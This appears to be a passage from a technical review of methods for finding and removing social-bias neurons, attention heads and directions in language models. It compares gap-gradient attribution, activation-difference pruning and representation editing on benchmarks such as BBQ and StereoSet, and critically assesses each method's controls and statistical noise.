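If a prompt describes a job applicant and asks for "Yes" or "No", testers can change the name and check whether the answer changes, much as they would with tabular data. Many studies instead measure stereotypes by giving the model a description, such as "this lonely person", and comparing the probabilities of "male" and "female". The group is then part of the output, so a gap between the two probabilities is not individual discrimination as defined at the start, though it may contribute to it.

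Language models also have far more units to rank. The census network that Zheng and colleagues tested had 124 hidden neurons, while Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in Meta's Llama family, has 131,072 in its feed-forward layers alone. These models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each word of the text and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward layer then processes each word's list separately. It has one row of hidden neurons and an output projection, a set of weights that turns their activations into an update to the word's list. Most researchers searching for bias examine these hidden neurons.

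### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, score a neuron by its contribution to the gap between two groups' probabilities. They tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in a missing word, with prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___". The score of a neuron with actual activation w̄ is

IG² = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁ | αw̄) − P(d₂ | αw̄)| / ∂w dα

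Here d₁ and d₂ are the words for the two groups, and P(d₁ | αw̄) is the probability of d₁ when the neuron's activation is αw̄. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its actual value. The method adds up the slope of the gap between the two words' probabilities over 20 steps.

Suppose the gap depends on a neuron's activation w as 0.1 + 0.05w², and the actual activation w̄ is 2. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3 as w rises from 0 to 2, so the neuron's contribution is 0.2. The slope at w is 0.1w, and the 20-step sum comes to 0.21. RUNNER's shortcut, which uses only the slope at w̄, would give 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, twice the true contribution.

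Since only one neuron varies along this path, the exact integral equals the change in the gap from switching that neuron on. A neuron that reacts strongly to gender but does not affect the output therefore scores zero. Two neurons that cancel each other out can still both appear important, as in the earlier four-neuron example.

Liu and colleagues then zeroed every neuron scoring at least a fifth of the highest score. In one test on gender with negative adjectives, this shrank the gap by 23 percent, while doubling the same neurons' activations widened it by 29 percent. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had very little effect. Because the method selects neurons by their effect on this gap, a separate benchmark is a stronger test. StereoSet compares sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" with versions that contradict the stereotype. Its stereotype score is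 the percentage of cases where the model prefers the stereotype, and the ideal is 50. Its language modelling score is the percentage where the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one.

| Model | Stereotype score, before / after | Language modelling score, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.93 / 52.78 | 87.29 / 86.64 |
| RoBERTa | 62.46 / 57.43 | 91.70 / 91.39 |
| FairBERTa | 58.62 / 53.44 | 91.90 / 91.05 |

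The repair removed 40 to 60 percent of the excess over 50 with almost no loss in language modelling performance. Choosing neurons by the gap is essential. When Liu and colleagues instead suppressed all neurons that mattered for either group's word, RoBERTa's language modelling score fell to 30.61.

In BERT, the method found an average of one neuron for gender and about 15 for ethnicity. These numbers are small partly because the threshold rises and falls with the highest score. If retraining halved every neuron's contribution, the number above the threshold would stay the same. FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on less stereotyped text, has almost as many bias neurons as RoBERTa (10.06 against 10.35 on average), but this count is a poor measure of how much bias remains.

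### The method on newer models

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method to three instruction-following models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They used pairs of sentences that mention different groups to locate neurons, and tested the result on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different groups. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown".

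For comparison, they also selected neurons by activation probability entropy. This method records how often each neuron is active in different kinds of text and picks those active mostly for one kind of stereotype, regardless of their effect on the output. Its selections can also reflect differences in style, because the neutral sentences came from Wikipedia.

| Model | Bias score: original / entropy / gap gradients | Accuracy on general questions: original / gap gradients |
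|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.07 | 53.5 / 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.47 | 57.1 / 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.29 | 41.0 / 39.5% |

Llama's 85 percent reduction in bias came with a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy, and the way BBQ calculates the score makes this loss a serious concern. The formula is

s = (1 − accuracy) · (2 · stereotyped / not "unknown" − 1)

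For ambiguous questions, the score simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by all answers. A model that always answers "unknown" and one that picks answers at random both score zero, so some of Llama's improvement could come from damage to the model rather than reduced bias. The share of "unknown" answers before and after, or a run with randomly chosen neurons, would help to distinguish the two. Gamboa and colleagues compare only the two selection methods.

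### Fairness Pruning

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, returned to activation differences, which can be computed without gradients on consumer hardware. They wrote 70 English and 100 Spanish prompt pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In one pair, a job applicant is Christian in one prompt and Muslim in the other, and both prompts end with "The interviewer thought". The two prompts in each pair must have the same number of tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads.

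Like NeuronFair, Martra and colleagues score each neuron by its average absolute activation difference over the pairs, but they first average each activation over all positions in the prompt. In these models, an activation is the product of a content value and a gate value. They measure this product where it enters the output projection, then zero all the weights of the highest-scoring neurons.

The experiments covered Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which has strong training in Spanish. The final layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. However, the score isn't adjusted for the size of each layer's activations, so this result could partly be due to the scale problem that affects NeuronFair.

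The table lists BBQ's bias scores for religion in English, in percent. A positive score means that stereotyped answers outnumber anti-stereotyped ones. In the last column, the text contains the answer.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
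| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but raised it on answerable ones, and zeroing 40 raised it on both. With all BBQ categories combined, the bias score on ambiguous questions rose in four of the eight experiments on this model and fell in the other four.

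Many of these changes may be noise. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions on religion, so a drop from 5.33 to 3.67 percent means the surplus of stereotyped answers shrank from 32 to 22. Because nearly every answer names one of the two people, each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Comparing the same questions before and after is more precise, but Martra and colleagues report neither error bars nor a control with random neurons. The larger model's shift of 4.5 points is the best evidence that the chosen neurons matter.

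Zeroing neurons selected for one category also increased bias in another. On ambiguous questions about religion in the Spanish version of BBQ, Salamandra favoured anti-stereotyped answers, with a score of −9.72 percent. Zeroing five neurons selected for the age category changed that score to −14.81 percent.

Removing neurons affected generated text just as unpredictably. The original Llama-3.2-1B had a police officer threaten to shoot a Black man; without five of its race neurons, it had the officer threaten only to search him. But the same change also led the model to add neighbours who "started to hate them" to a story about a Latino family, which the original model had not done.

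Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their score, which mixes neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that weaken it. They propose keeping the sign of the activation difference. The sign alone wouldn't show whether a neuron strengthens or weakens the stereotype, because that also depends on its outgoing weights. Integrated gap gradients account for both the activation difference and the outgoing weights.

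The models kept between 97.6 and 101.3 percent of their original results on tests of language modelling, knowledge and reasoning. The paper's abstract links the average of 99.49 percent to interventions on up to 40 neurons, but the capability tests covered only interventions on five or 20. These percentages can also understate a loss of ability, because guessing earns some points. Llama-3.2-1B answered 32 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would still count as 78 percent retained. The actual losses were still small. The largest drop on the reasoning test was 0.77 percentage points, in a model that had originally scored 12 points above guessing.

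### Random units and broken answers

Selected neurons have generally done better than random ones in studies that compared them. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports 50 random selections for each StereoSet domain on Llama-3.1. The neurons its method chose brought the stereotype score closer to 50 than the random ones did, with only a marginal loss of language modelling ability in one domain.

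*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports more mixed results for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 Small, removing about 5 percent of the neurons in attention heads left a classifier unable to detect stereotypes from the model's activations. But zeroing the neurons with the highest Shapley values barely reduced either model's own preference for stereotypes.

The most thorough control comes from *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), which tested DiffHeads, a method that switches off selected attention heads, on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models play a role and answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. DiffHeads selects heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones, and this test switched off ten per model.

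Alam compared removing the selected heads with removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Qwen gave unfair answers 76.2 percent of the time with no heads removed. Removing random heads produced rates from 64.1 to 100 percent, so a single random set would have been almost useless as a control. Removing the selected heads raised the rate to 77.5 or 87.3 percent, depending on how Alam interpreted an ambiguous part of the method.

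One selection of neurons in Llama appeared to lower the rate of unfair answers from 70.8 to 58.2 percent, but 25 of the 80 answers were then unclassifiable. Alam excluded these from the rate and discarded the result. Counting them as "not unfair" would have lowered the rate to 40 percent and made a broken model look much fairer.

Removing the heads most associated with fair answers reliably made both models refuse less often, so the experiment could detect real effects. However, it used only 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, so a larger version might find heads that this one missed. Changing the prompt had a much greater effect than removing the selected heads. In a separate test on Qwen, dropping the role-play instructions reduced unfair answers from 96.7 to 18.0 percent.

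### Separating stereotypes from knowledge

A language model must be able to link "she" to a woman, so a repair that removes all information about gender would damage it. *GKnow* (2026) compares prompts in which a fact determines a person's gender with prompts in which only a stereotype suggests it. Zeroing the neurons linked only to the stereotype prompts didn't change the model's final predictions. Zeroing the main set of neurons had a larger effect, but it also made personal pronouns less likely. Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect.

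Features learned by a sparse autoencoder may separate demographic knowledge from stereotypes better than neurons do. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that translates a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used such features in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to match names with a race or gender, which requires knowledge, and to do the same for 41 professions, where any answer is a stereotype.

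Researchers selected features either by their effect on the predicted word or by how closely their activity correlated with a group. Removing the features chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognizing names. In one case, bias fell by 6 percent and accuracy on names rose slightly.

The ranking reversed for the education levels that the model assigned to professions. Removing features chosen by their effect on the output increased bias, and removing features chosen by correlation worked better. Measuring the effect on the output is therefore not always the better way to choose features, even though it is more relevant to repair.

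### Hiring and admissions

In these studies the prompt includes the protected attribute and the model makes a decision, so they come closest to the tests on tabular data. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names that suggest a race and gender. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were simple and told them not to discriminate. Adding a company's name, location and culture description made interview rates differ by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

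Their repair edits directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the numbers in a word's list, in this case the combination that best separates the average activations for two groups. For activations v, a direction u of length one and a neutral value b, the edit is

v′ = v − (u·v − b) · u

If u·v averages 3 for men and 1 for women, b is 2, and u·v becomes 2 for everyone. This is like freezing a neuron at a value halfway between the two groups' averages, but the model applies it at every word and in every layer.

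Across four open models, the edit reduced bias to below 2.5 percent in every setting and usually below 1 percent. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from invented scenarios with explicit groups and names, but the edit also worked on real résumés in which only membership in a college's alumni network suggested the candidate's race. This is good evidence that the edit affects something the models use when they treat candidates differently.

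Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success on smaller models. They trained a method to find a "race subspace", a set of directions in one layer whose contents can be swapped between two applicants with the same effect as swapping their names. Averaging the subspace over applicants reduced bias by 37 to 57 percent in Gemma 2B. The subspace takes up 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, about a quarter, so it barely narrows down where the model represents race.

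A model can also represent groups differently without making different decisions about them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction that separates statements by experts from statements by beginners. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along this direction raised the share of candidates hired from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing it the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8 percent.

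In a separate task with professional questions, mentioning the user's race, gender or income shifted the activations along this direction. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly with race or gender. A shift in activations is a reason to test the model's decisions more widely, but it isn't discrimination by itself. The researchers chose the push used in the hiring experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift caused by a demographic word would change anyone's outcome.

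### Across prompts, attributes and languages

Rewording a prompt changes the selected neurons less than changing the comparison it makes. Liu and colleagues found that in BERT, about 11 of the 15 neurons selected for an ethnic comparison stayed the same across 17 sentence templates. Different comparisons shared almost no neurons, even though two could differ only in whether the adjective was negative or positive.

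In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested removing neurons as a way to repair bias. They asked Llama-3-8B how much to offer a seller whose name suggested a Black or white person. They then removed neurons that ranked in the top 40 percent for Black names but not in the top 35 percent for white names. They measured the gap between the suggested prices in standard deviations, with negative values meaning lower offers to sellers with Black names.

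| Source of the selected units | Gap, neurons removed | Gap, attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other purchases | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other subjects, such as finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Ma, Salinas and colleagues conclude that there is no universal "bias neuron". The design exaggerates the decline somewhat. The two thresholds ensure that a selection from one prompt contains at least 5 percent of the neurons, while the selections for other purchases and subjects keep only neurons that several prompts share. These latter selections are therefore smaller, and removing fewer neurons should have less effect.

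Experiments on directions gave conflicting results about transfer. The race subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for university admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated race outright. The edit by Karvonen and Marks worked across formats and companies. Their models were larger, and they edited every layer, which leaves fewer places where race could influence the decision. A repair that covers the whole network may transfer better because it doesn't depend on finding the right place to edit.

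Different protected attributes share some units. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) reports that the heads that influence one kind of bias in GPT-2 tend to influence others, except for religion. In the Llama models that Martra and colleagues tested, any two categories shared between a third and a half of their top 1 percent of neurons. Gamboa and colleagues found overlaps from 11 to 81 percent among the top 500 neurons for each attribute. Suppressing neurons for one attribute can therefore easily affect another, as happened with age and religion in Salamandra.

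Bias neurons only partly overlap across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 500 neurons for English and Chinese overlapped by 30.6 percent, and those for Chinese and Filipino by 12 percent. Two random sets of 500 would share less than one neuron on average, so even the lower figure is far above chance. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. But their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while the other languages had up to seven attributes, so the choice of attributes may explain part of the difference.
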